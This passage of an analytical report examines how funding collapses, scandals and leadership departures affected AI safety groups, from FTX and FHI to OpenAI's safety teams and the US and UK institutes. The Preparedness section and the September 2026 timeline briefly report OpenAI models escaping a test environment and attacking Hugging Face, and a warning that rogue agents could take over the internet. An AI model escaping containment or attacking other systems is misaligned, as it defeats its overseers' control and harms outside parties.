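The financial and reputational effects of FTX's collapse are harder to separate at Effective Ventures. The two charities paid in full and hired the law firm Mintz to investigate their ties to FTX. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures still announced that it would split its projects into independent organizations, because the year's events had made the drawbacks of centralization more obvious. While the projects were legally joined, a claim against one could threaten all the others. That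 danger would have existed even if the public had never heard of FTX. Effective Ventures also changed some of its controls, such as its checks on donors.

The Mintz finding did not settle whether leaders had missed warnings, a question that can damage a movement's legitimacy long after its lawyers have closed the financial case. Much of the staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had left together in 2018. In comments under the Future Fund team's resignation letter, one former employee described a "flagrant disregard" for legal safeguards then. Another, who left around the same time, thought parts of that story were overstated and denied any elaborate conspiracy.

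A better test would compare groups that took FTX money with similar groups that did not. But both faced Open Philanthropy's higher standard for grants, so the comparison would understate the harm. It would also measure only the effect of losing FTX money and miss the reputational harm, because donors who had come to distrust effective altruism had no particular reason to check which groups had received FTX grants.

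### Funding after the collapse

Open Philanthropy recommended about $400 million in grants across all causes in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022, Berger reported, and its annual giving then rose to more than $750 million. Funding for AI safety, however, seems to have dipped or stalled before it grew. In 2023 the major funders linked to effective altruism expected to spend less on it than the year before. That year Lightspeed Grants, a new program, had about $5 million to give and received about 600 applications, or roughly $8,000 per application.

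Funding rose after that, but the size of the increase is unclear. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, and all AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million. This last figure is almost certainly too low, because it is based on a total of about $20 million for all of SFF's giving that year, which SFF now puts at $41 million. It also uses a narrow definition of AI safety, so it is not comparable to the $566 million for 2025 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* table.

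*Historical EA funding data* (2025) shows that effective altruism's overall giving has declined steadily since 2022, and that global health has been squeezed as more of the money went to AI and other long-term priorities. Its 2025 figures are rough. If the pattern holds, total funding for the movement associated with Bankman-Fried fell while funding for its AI work grew.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public interest in AI jumped. Without FTX's fraud, the AI safety field might still have had the Future Fund when that interest grew.

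### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed. Its researchers studied threats to humanity's survival and other questions about its long-term future. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. The institute also trained or employed many people who later became prominent in the field.

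FHI depended on Bostrom for its ideas and public standing, but it was formally part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and could not hire or raise money without the faculty's approval. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020.

Anders Sandberg, a longtime FHI researcher, described the friction in a final report on the institute. Staff joked about a unit of administrative work called the "Oxford," equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also partly blamed FHI, which had outgrown its place in the university and sometimes misjudged how colleagues elsewhere would take its messages.

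In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to an internet mailing list in the mid-1990s, which contained a racial slur and a claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He included an apology and explained that someone was reportedly searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. Many readers thought the apology evasive, particularly on whether genes explain differences in test scores between racial groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words, two months after the FTX collapse had put the effective altruism movement under scrutiny. Oxford investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

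In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

The freeze began more than two years before the email, so the email can't explain it. A lack of willing donors doesn't explain it well either, since Open Philanthropy had committed more than £10 million to FHI in 2018. The freeze could have closed the institute without any scandal. If an institute has 30 researchers on three-year contracts, ten of which end each year, and it cannot hire or raise money, it will have no researchers left after three years. FHI's freeze lasted longer than that.

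The scandal may still have affected the final decision. It gave the faculty another reason to let the institute go and made it harder for people outside Oxford to object in public, though there is no direct evidence of this. The university said only that it had decided on closure after one of its regular reviews of how it organizes research. Most details of the dispute come from former FHI staff, who had reasons to prefer a story about bureaucracy to one about racism. Even allowing for that, the dispute was probably the main cause, given the dates.

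FHI is therefore a doubtful example of key-person dependence. It still had its founder when it lost the support of its host university, which controlled its hiring and bank account. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, became an independent nonprofit in 2021, before the email surfaced, and is still one of the best-known groups in AI policy. Independence probably helped, but the centre also had its own leaders, funders and subject by then, and a weaker group might not have been able to leave.

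Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's staff kept working after it closed. Bostrom left Oxford and set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small nonprofit. Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Toby Ord, who cofounded effective altruism, stayed at Oxford and joined its AI governance initiative. Others had already left, including Allan Dafoe, who went from the governance group to Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, who cofounded a company called Aligned AI.

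The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ended an unusual place where philosophers, mathematicians and policy researchers could work together for years on questions that few departments would support. In 2024 Habryka hoped that Lightcone's campus would one day house a group worthy of the nickname "FHI of the West." He had considered creating one in a single push but decided to build it up slowly. Nobody has measured how much research the field lost because of the closure. Counting the papers of former staff would help, but it would miss the work that new recruits might have done at the institute.

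### Famous cases and quiet ones

Both cases are well known because they ended badly. Suppose 100 organizations each lose an important backer or leader, and five of them collapse. If journalists cover four of the five collapses and only one of the 95 survivals, four out of five known cases will be collapses, though the true rate is 5%. Case histories therefore can't establish how often a departure or scandal brings an organization down. They can show how harm spreads, and the order of events can rule out some causes, as it does for the Bostrom email and the hiring freeze.

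FTX is also an extreme case because its key person was a major donor, the face of a movement and a criminal whose gifts creditors could reclaim. When a funder dies or loses interest, grantees lose income but usually don't face lawsuits.

Lightcone lost one of its main funders when Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking. No crime or public scandal prompted the decision, and most people outside the movement never heard of it. For the groups in those areas, it may have been as serious as the loss of the Future Fund was for others.

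The record of FTX's own grantees has the same gap. Longview Philanthropy, which received Future Fund money to pass on to other projects, directed more than $75 million in 2025, and Lightcone survived to run its own grant round. Organizations like these publish accounts of what happened to them. But 119 of the fund's 262 grants by mid-2022 were for less than $50,000, many of them to people trying out a new line of work. Nobody seems to have traced how many of those people stayed in the field.

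## Case histories: departures from company safety teams and government institutes

Company safety teams and government institutes do not depend on philanthropists, but they can still lose a leader or be shut down. In the best-known case, a year after FTX failed, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to reinstate him.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.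 Removing Altman took four votes, and on November 17 Sutskever and the three outside members voted to remove him.

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news moments before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit that day. Three senior researchers quit that night.

Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, as did Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive. The directors reportedly asked Dario Amodei to become chief executive and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but he declined. On Sunday night they gave the job to Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

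On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board.

The directors were right about their legal power. But if everyone who signed the letter threatening to resign had left, the board would have controlled OpenAI's models and contracts with less than a tenth of its staff. Microsoft's job offer mattered greatly because it let employees make that threat at little risk to themselves.

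Staff also had financial reasons to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. The signatures don't show how many people were loyal to Altman and how many were protecting their savings. The staff would have gone with him in either case, so OpenAI depended on him as a key person.

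The episode probably overstates how much OpenAI would lose in a planned succession. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to block it if warned. Because of that secrecy, they had not settled on a successor, won allies among the investors or made their case to staff. If they had, they might have kept enough people to hold out against reinstating him.

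Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new members. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's firing. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances, and found that Altman's conduct had not required removal. Altman rejoined the board that month. Toner kept her Georgetown post and became better known, and in May she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Sutskever left OpenAI the same month and soon founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

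Some people blamed effective altruism for the firing. The investor Vinod Khosla publicly blamed the directors' attachment to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no known ties to the movement, but the firing also needed their votes. If WilmerHale was right about the motive, the dispute that damaged the movement's reputation was mostly about trust in one executive.

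### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

The crisis also weakened Superalignment, a safety team that Sutskever co-led. OpenAI had set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than their makers, and had promised the team 20% of its computing power. After November the team had a leader who had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, and OpenAI dissolved it six months later. The table lists OpenAI's safety teams and their leaders from then on.

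| Date | Team or post | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved as Sutskever and co-lead Jan Leike left | Other OpenAI teams; Leike to Anthropic; Sutskever to his own company |
| July 2024 | Preparedness | OpenAI reassigned its head, Aleksander Mądry | Stayed, under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| August 2024 | Alignment lead | John Schulman left | Schulman to Anthropic, then to the startup Thinking Machines |
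| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Dissolved as Miles Brundage left | Other OpenAI departments; Brundage to independent work |
| November 2024 | Safety lead | Lilian Weng left | Weng later to Thinking Machines |
| Spring 2025 | Preparedness | Candela stepped down | Several OpenAI teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Dissolved; its leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist | Seven staff to other OpenAI teams |
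| July 2026 | Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro ceased to be head; dissolution reported and denied | Senior staff under OpenAI's head of safety |
| Summer 2026 | Head of safety | Johannes Heidecke left | Stayed, under Saachi Jain |
| August 2026 | Head of ethics | Chloé Bakalar left | Unclear |

Most of the entries up to spring 2025 come from Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covers the industry.

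One way to separate a person's exit from a company's decision is to check whether the leader or the team lasted longer. Josh Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, remained at the company after the team closed. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that Achiam and all seven employees stayed at the company, so nobody's departure can explain the closure. The closure may have affected little research. OpenAI described the group as "a support function" for explaining the mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, and AIChief's *OpenAI axes mission alignment team focused on AI safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that its members would continue similar work.

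Superalignment is harder to classify, because OpenAI dissolved the team in the same month that its two leaders left. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised. If so, OpenAI had deprived the team of resources before its leaders left, and their resignations were as much a consequence of that choice as a cause of the closure. Some of the work then moved to a rival, Anthropic, where Leike went on to lead similar research.

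Brundage's exit comes closest to one person's departure ending a team. He had advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work. One reason he gave for resigning was the limits on what he could publish, and he wrote that no leading company was ready for AGI. Even in this case, his departure only gave OpenAI an occasion to decide the team's future, and the company chose to split up the group when it could have appointed a successor.

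### Preparedness, a team with three heads

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, outlasted several leaders. It had a named head for roughly 20 of the 32 months after December 2023, when OpenAI published the team's first framework: Mądry for about seven, Candela for eight and Scandinaro for five. OpenAI recruited Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, according to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026). The post had by then been open for most of a year.

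OpenAI's preparedness work continued after Candela gave up the job to become an intern on a healthcare project. A few weeks later, in April 2025, the company published a second version of its framework. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work, and that decisions went through a committee of staff whose leadership rotated every year. Rotating the leadership reduces dependence on one person, but OpenAI did not publish the committee's membership, so outsiders could not tell who was responsible.

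In August 2026, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engadget apologized for repeating the claim and reported in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found both sides agreed that senior staff handled biological and cyber risks separately and that OpenAI named Jain, its head of safety, as the person they reported to. They disagreed about whether this arrangement still amounted to a team, and OpenAI had described much the same arrangement a year earlier.

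Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture. Goryachev, a consultant who treats the dissolution as fact, adds that a duty shared among busy people tends to lose out to product deadlines. This is plausible but hard to check from outside. Goryachev also notes that OpenAI had paused an unreleased model because of its own assessment of cyber risk, which suggests the process could still stop a model.

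A spokesperson's statement that a researcher "moved within the company" may also be generous, since someone who changes teams may do the same work with less time or influence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and that month the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The second framework also dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in dangerous subjects. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler welcomed the update but criticized that change. OpenAI could have made each of these cuts even if no safety leader had left. Its safety work therefore seems to depend less on the people who run the teams than on what Altman and other senior executives are willing to support, and the events of November 2023 had made Altman very hard to remove.

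### Turnover and moves to rivals

The safety exits of 2026 look less unusual when compared with other departures from OpenAI. Goryachev notes that Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left the company during the year, including senior commercial staff. Bakalar left after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026), but one of the departing business executives had stayed only eight months. OpenAI was cutting projects before selling shares to the public, and had closed its video app Sora. Showing that it was singling out safety would require comparing the exit rate among safety leaders with the rate among other managers of similar rank.

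When safety researchers move to a rival, the field keeps their knowledge. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, though Schulman left after about six months. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Researchers who move lose access to their old company's code, data and unreleased models, and have to learn new systems. Such moves can also increase the field's shared risk. If more of the best researchers gather at Anthropic, a political attack on that company would affect more of the field.

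Anthropic has also lost safety staff, including Jacob Coxon and Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and resigned in February 2026. Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is" for stated values to govern decisions. In the newsletter essay *The Office With No Veto*, Roko's Basilisk argues that such exits have a common cause: safety chiefs answer for the harm a model might do, but others control its release date and the budget, so resigning is the only power they reliably have. The argument fits Leike well, but less so people who gave no reason for leaving. Because the essay starts from resignations, it also misses safety leaders who won their arguments and stayed.

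### The American institute

Government institutes have no product to sell, but they answer to politicians. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House aide, became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in early 2024. She left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the order behind its creation. Awesome Capital's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves* (2025) called her "a face of US AI policy on the world stage," which suggests that losing her would harm the institute.

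Later that month, the administration included the institute in mass firings of recently hired federal staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), and its employees were not invited to an international AI summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for," with as many as 500 jobs at risk in its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

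The center kept publishing even though the post of director stayed vacant for more than a year. In September 2025 it released a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found weaker and less secure than American ones. Its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued after Kelly left, so access to those companies evidently depended more on the center than on its director.

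*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the center's director and reversed its decision within days. Trump had turned against Anthropic two months earlier, so the reversal may have been reputational contagion from Burns's former employer, though the timing alone cannot establish this. Chris Fall became director instead, and in May the center agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the older agreements had been renegotiated.

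In June, when Chris Fall was still director, officials told CAISI to pause its public model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Fall resigned on July 20 without a public explanation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts his time in the job at roughly three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs the parent agency, became acting head.

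The order of events matters here, as it did at the Future of Humanity Institute. The center published without a permanent director in 2025 and stopped publishing while it had one in 2026, so the vacancy cannot have caused the stop. Some work may also have continued out of public view, because the June order moved tests of models' hacking abilities into a classified process.

In November the center still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften the center's findings, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more money. By early December the center had gone without a permanent head for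 about 22 of the 37 months it had existed.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute changed leaders almost as often. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, took charge of AI at the science department in August 2025, a post that includes responsibility for the institute, according to the government profile *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded him on an interim basis. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the choice as a shift from safety towards defense.

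Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete became director. The technology chief, Jade Leung, stepped down a month later for personal reasons. Meanwhile, the UK had changed prime ministers and the government had scrapped the science department.

The AI Security Institute kept publishing throughout. While Beaumont was interim director, the journal Science published its experiments on how chatbots persuade people. A study of AI hacking skills featured on the institute's website found that the best openly available models matched leading closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months measured through most of 2025. Some of this output is weak evidence of Beaumont's influence, because large experiments take many months and work published under a new director often began under the last one. The effect of the 2026 changes may not show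 until well into 2027.

Several differences could explain why Britain's institute did better. People who left its leadership mostly stayed connected to it. Ilott moved to a post above the institute, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would remain as vice-chair and part-time adviser. De Zoete already knew the institute, having helped set it up, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) notes. The American center had a long vacancy, a reversed appointment and a resignation after three months, with no comparable handover.

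The institutes also differed in funding and political support. The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The new administration in Washington had campaigned against its predecessor's AI policy, whereas British governments kept supporting their institute. With only two institutes and so many differences, the comparison can't show how much the smoother handovers helped. It suggests that an institute with money and political support can change directors twice in a year and still do its work.

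The British institute may be more exposed to losing a company's cooperation than to losing a director. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, but it has no legal power to make companies share them, and its access has come under threat. Leung had worked at OpenAI before joining the government, and such personal ties may make cooperation easier. But a new director cannot make up for a company that stops cooperating, because only a handful of companies make the most capable models.

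## Surveys of opinion after FTX and during the 2026 attacks on effective altruism

Researchers need surveys to measure lost trust, which does not appear in accounts or staff lists as the loss of a funder or team does. Pollsters gathered evidence relevant to AI safety after the FTX collapse of November 2022 and again in September 2026, when officials in Washington attacked effective altruism after a series of public warnings about AI. Most asked about the movement or AI in general, and few asked about AI safety organizations, so the results describe the field only indirectly.

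### What members thought after FTX

The largest survey of the movement's own members is *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (December 2022) by Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that runs the movement's annual survey. Rethink Priorities added the FTX questions in collaboration with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organizations respondents had to judge. Of the 1,312 respondents, 1,012 answered the questions as an extra section of the annual survey, and 300 used a separate form for people who had already finished it.

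On average, respondents rated their satisfaction with the movement 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 53% reported no change, 43% a fall and 4% a rise. About one in seven reported a fall of two points or more.

People may misremember how they felt before a shock, but Rethink Priorities could partly check for this because the annual survey had opened before FTX failed. Comparing answers by date showed that ratings fell after the crisis began. More engaged members tend to answer early, which could produce a decline without anyone changing their mind. But ratings also fell within each level of engagement, so the drop probably reflected a real change in opinion.

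A half-point drop is a good share of the range that respondents use. People who rate a movement at three out of ten have usually left it and no longer answer its surveys, so most ratings fall in the upper part of the scale.

Members mainly blamed people and institutions. The crisis gave 58% of respondents concerns about the organizations that support the movement as a whole, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, 48% concerns about those organizations' leaders, and 55% concerns about the community and its norms. Only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles, while 66% said they had none. Most members, then, did not think the movement's ethics had led to the fraud, though donors and officials outside the movement may have thought otherwise.

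About 31% of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting people who had worked at FTX or its sister firm. Rethink Priorities also asked about three organizations, and large majorities tended to trust each of them. Open Philanthropy, AI safety's main funder, was trusted most, followed by the careers service 80,000 Hours and then the Centre for Effective Altruism. The most engaged members trusted Open Philanthropy more than others did and the Centre less.

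People who prioritized AI and other long-term risks reported less concern on every question than the rest, so the part of the movement that supplies AI safety with staff and donors seems to have lost the least confidence. But the survey closed on January 1, 2023, before Bostrom published his old email and before the allegation that leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried became public.

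### The follow-up a year later

Rethink Priorities surveyed members again between December 11, 2023, and January 3, 2024, and received only 398 responses. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 in the first survey after the collapse. Among respondents matched across both surveys, average satisfaction fell by 0.41, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.86.

Respondents nevertheless believed that things had improved, because they remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse. They also remembered that time as worse than they had rated it in 2022. Rethink Priorities suggested that people were recalling a low point some time after the first survey, when more details had come out. If so, satisfaction fell further in 2023 and then partly recovered.

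The follow-up included the statement that the movement "currently has a vacuum of leadership." About 41% agreed, 22% disagreed, and 37% took neither side. One of the researchers later gave the question little weight, worrying that its wording was leading and that unhappy people would agree with it whatever they thought of the leaders. Members of a movement might answer this way after losing faith in the few public figures it had relied on, or because they had never wanted leaders.

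By then FTX was one complaint among several. Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 22% cited the movement's choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% its leadership, 13% FTX, and 4% the OpenAI board crisis. About 16% thought the movement paid too much attention to AI and other long-term risks. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had fallen slightly since 2022, while the change for 80,000 Hours was too small to be sure of.

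About 31% of members had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, but only 2.5% had stopped donating to them. This is good news for AI safety groups that can raise money under their own names, but less so for groups that recruit through the movement.

### Who answers, and who has left

Surveys of members miss the people a scandal has driven away. Suppose a movement of 1,000 people has an average satisfaction of 7.5, and the 100 unhappiest, who average 4, leave. The average among those who remain rises to about 7.9. Angry members may also be keener to fill in a questionnaire about the crisis, which would lower the average. In the follow-up, people recruited through an email list of earlier volunteers were more satisfied than those recruited mainly through the movement's online forum, so the choice of invitation alone could shift the result.

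Records of behavior avoid this problem, and they show a bigger drop than the surveys. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70% from 2022 to 2023. The movement's newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month until FTX collapsed, then lost about 150 a month over most of the following year. The number of donors to EA Funds, which pools small gifts, had grown in every earlier year but was about a fifth lower in September 2023 than a year earlier. 80,000 Hours, however, reported no large effect.

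Reputational damage from FTX explains only part of these declines. A heavily promoted book by MacAskill had brought in many newcomers in the second half of 2022, which made the next year look worse by comparison. FTX's money had also paid for some of the outreach. The figures cover the whole movement, including work on malaria and animal welfare, and the AI safety workforce was growing at the time.

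### Students and the general public

Few people outside effective altruism had connected it with FTX. In a survey of university students between November 2022 and February 2023, most had never heard of the movement. Of the 233 who had, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it was or where they had first heard of it. In May 2023, organizers of student groups rated their worry about how others on campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two brought up FTX, and both said it had done no visible harm.

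Rethink Priorities found much the same among American adults in early 2023. About 99% of those aware of the movement did not mention FTX, and their attitudes were positive. Those who knew about both viewed the movement much less favorably, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few of them.

These surveys measured how readily FTX came to mind. A student could think less of effective altruism because of the fraud and still define it as "giving to effective charities." Bankman-Fried's trial brought more publicity but did not begin until October 2023.

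Even the number of people who have heard of effective altruism is uncertain. The polling firm YouGov found in 2023 that 22% of 1,000 Americans said they were familiar with it, and that 81% of those approved. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* disputes the first figure, estimating that about 16% of adults would claim to have heard of the movement, but that only about 3% seemed to have done so, or about 1% under a stricter check. If 3% is right, roughly 30 of YouGov's respondents knew what they were being asked about, and the other 190 or so who claimed familiarity were probably reacting to the pleasant-sounding name.

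Most of the public had never heard of effective altruism, so FTX could hardly reduce their trust in it. AI safety is more exposed to the opinions of the small groups who had heard of it, namely donors, recruits, journalists and officials. Some people in the movement believed that FTX had alarmed those working in policy more than others. If true, that would be the most important finding for AI safety, but no survey seems to have tested it.

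### September 2026

Effective altruism became much better known in the autumn of 2026. The table lists the main events, beginning with the incident at OpenAI that set off much of the debate.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose that experimental models escaped a test environment |
| July 28 | About 1,300 employees of AI companies sign an open letter calling for a slower pace |
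| September 8 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorse slower development |
| September 14 | Trump calls the danger from AI a hoax |
| Mid-September | The Pentagon and other officials begin attacking effective altruism by name |
| Week of September 21 | A memo against the movement and Amodei circulates in the White House |

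Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, posted his reasons for quitting on X on a Tuesday night, and most of the coverage followed on September 9. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

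Anthropic lost little knowledge when Coxon left, since he had worked there for only four months. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had never seen the company compromise on safety, but that pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. Although he had no public profile, he drew more attention than most of the field's leaders ever have. His warning carried weight because of where he worked and what he gave up, so the field's public influence may depend less on its famous advocates than their prominence suggests.

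Four days later Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of advanced models and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all endorsed it within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. By September 16, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea in the wider industry.

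The administration responded immediately. Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax," and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Emil Michael, a department under secretary, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian" on Fox News. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and current adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to the movement (Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the messages also went out as memes and that officials cast effective altruists as the enemy.

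The attacks fit the definition of a discrediting campaign better than most political criticism does, because several officials pushed the same message about the same group within days. Forlini and Nolan describe them as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could turn into legislation. The movement's politics and youth made it easy to attack. In a 2024 survey, 70% of respondents leaned left, and their average age was 32. Such surveys overrepresent the most committed members, but opponents had no reason to correct for that.

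### Why the polls cannot isolate the campaign's effect

Soon after the campaign began, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini and Nolan thought hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks started, which would suggest that the campaign had failed or backfired.

The poll can't support that conclusion. Suppose 55% of Americans had seen such a risk in August, Coxon's posts and the company chiefs' warnings added ten points, and the campaign then took away two. A pollster would find 63% in late September. The campaign would have reduced worry, but anyone comparing the two figures would think it had increased it. The August figure and both effects are invented, and many other combinations would give the same 63%.

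Separating the effects of the warnings from those of the campaign would take a group of people who heard only the warnings, and the United States had no such group. Comparing Republicans with Democrats would not solve the problem. Republicans are more likely to believe Trump, but the two parties' views of AI might have diverged anyway, and Democrats were hearing criticism of effective altruism from their own side. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), a New Republic article, calls the movement a justification for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's elite wanted to build. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous."

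A difference-in-differences comparison with another country might work better. People in Canada or Britain also read about Coxon and Amodei, but had less reason to follow a Pentagon slogan. Both countries would need to be asked identical questions before and after September, because someone may see a "moderate risk" of catastrophe and still not call themselves "very concerned," so polls with different questions can differ by many points even when nobody has changed their mind. The comparison would still rest on the parallel trends assumption.

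The effect on the movement's own name may be easier to measure. Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 American adults about charitable giving and effective altruism in the summer of 2024 for its Pulse project. *Wave 2 of Pulse* covers about 5,600 more in early 2025 and includes questions about concern over AI. Another wave could show how many more people now recognize the movement and whether they like it. It could not easily show whether the attacks or other coverage had changed their opinions, since The Economist also put effective altruism on its cover that October and called it "this century's biggest idea."

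*The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a post in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. That may well be true, but the YouGov result shows that such a figure can mean little. People who choose to learn about a movement also tend to like it more than people who first hear of it from an opponent, and after September many more Americans were in the second group.

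### The charge of coordination

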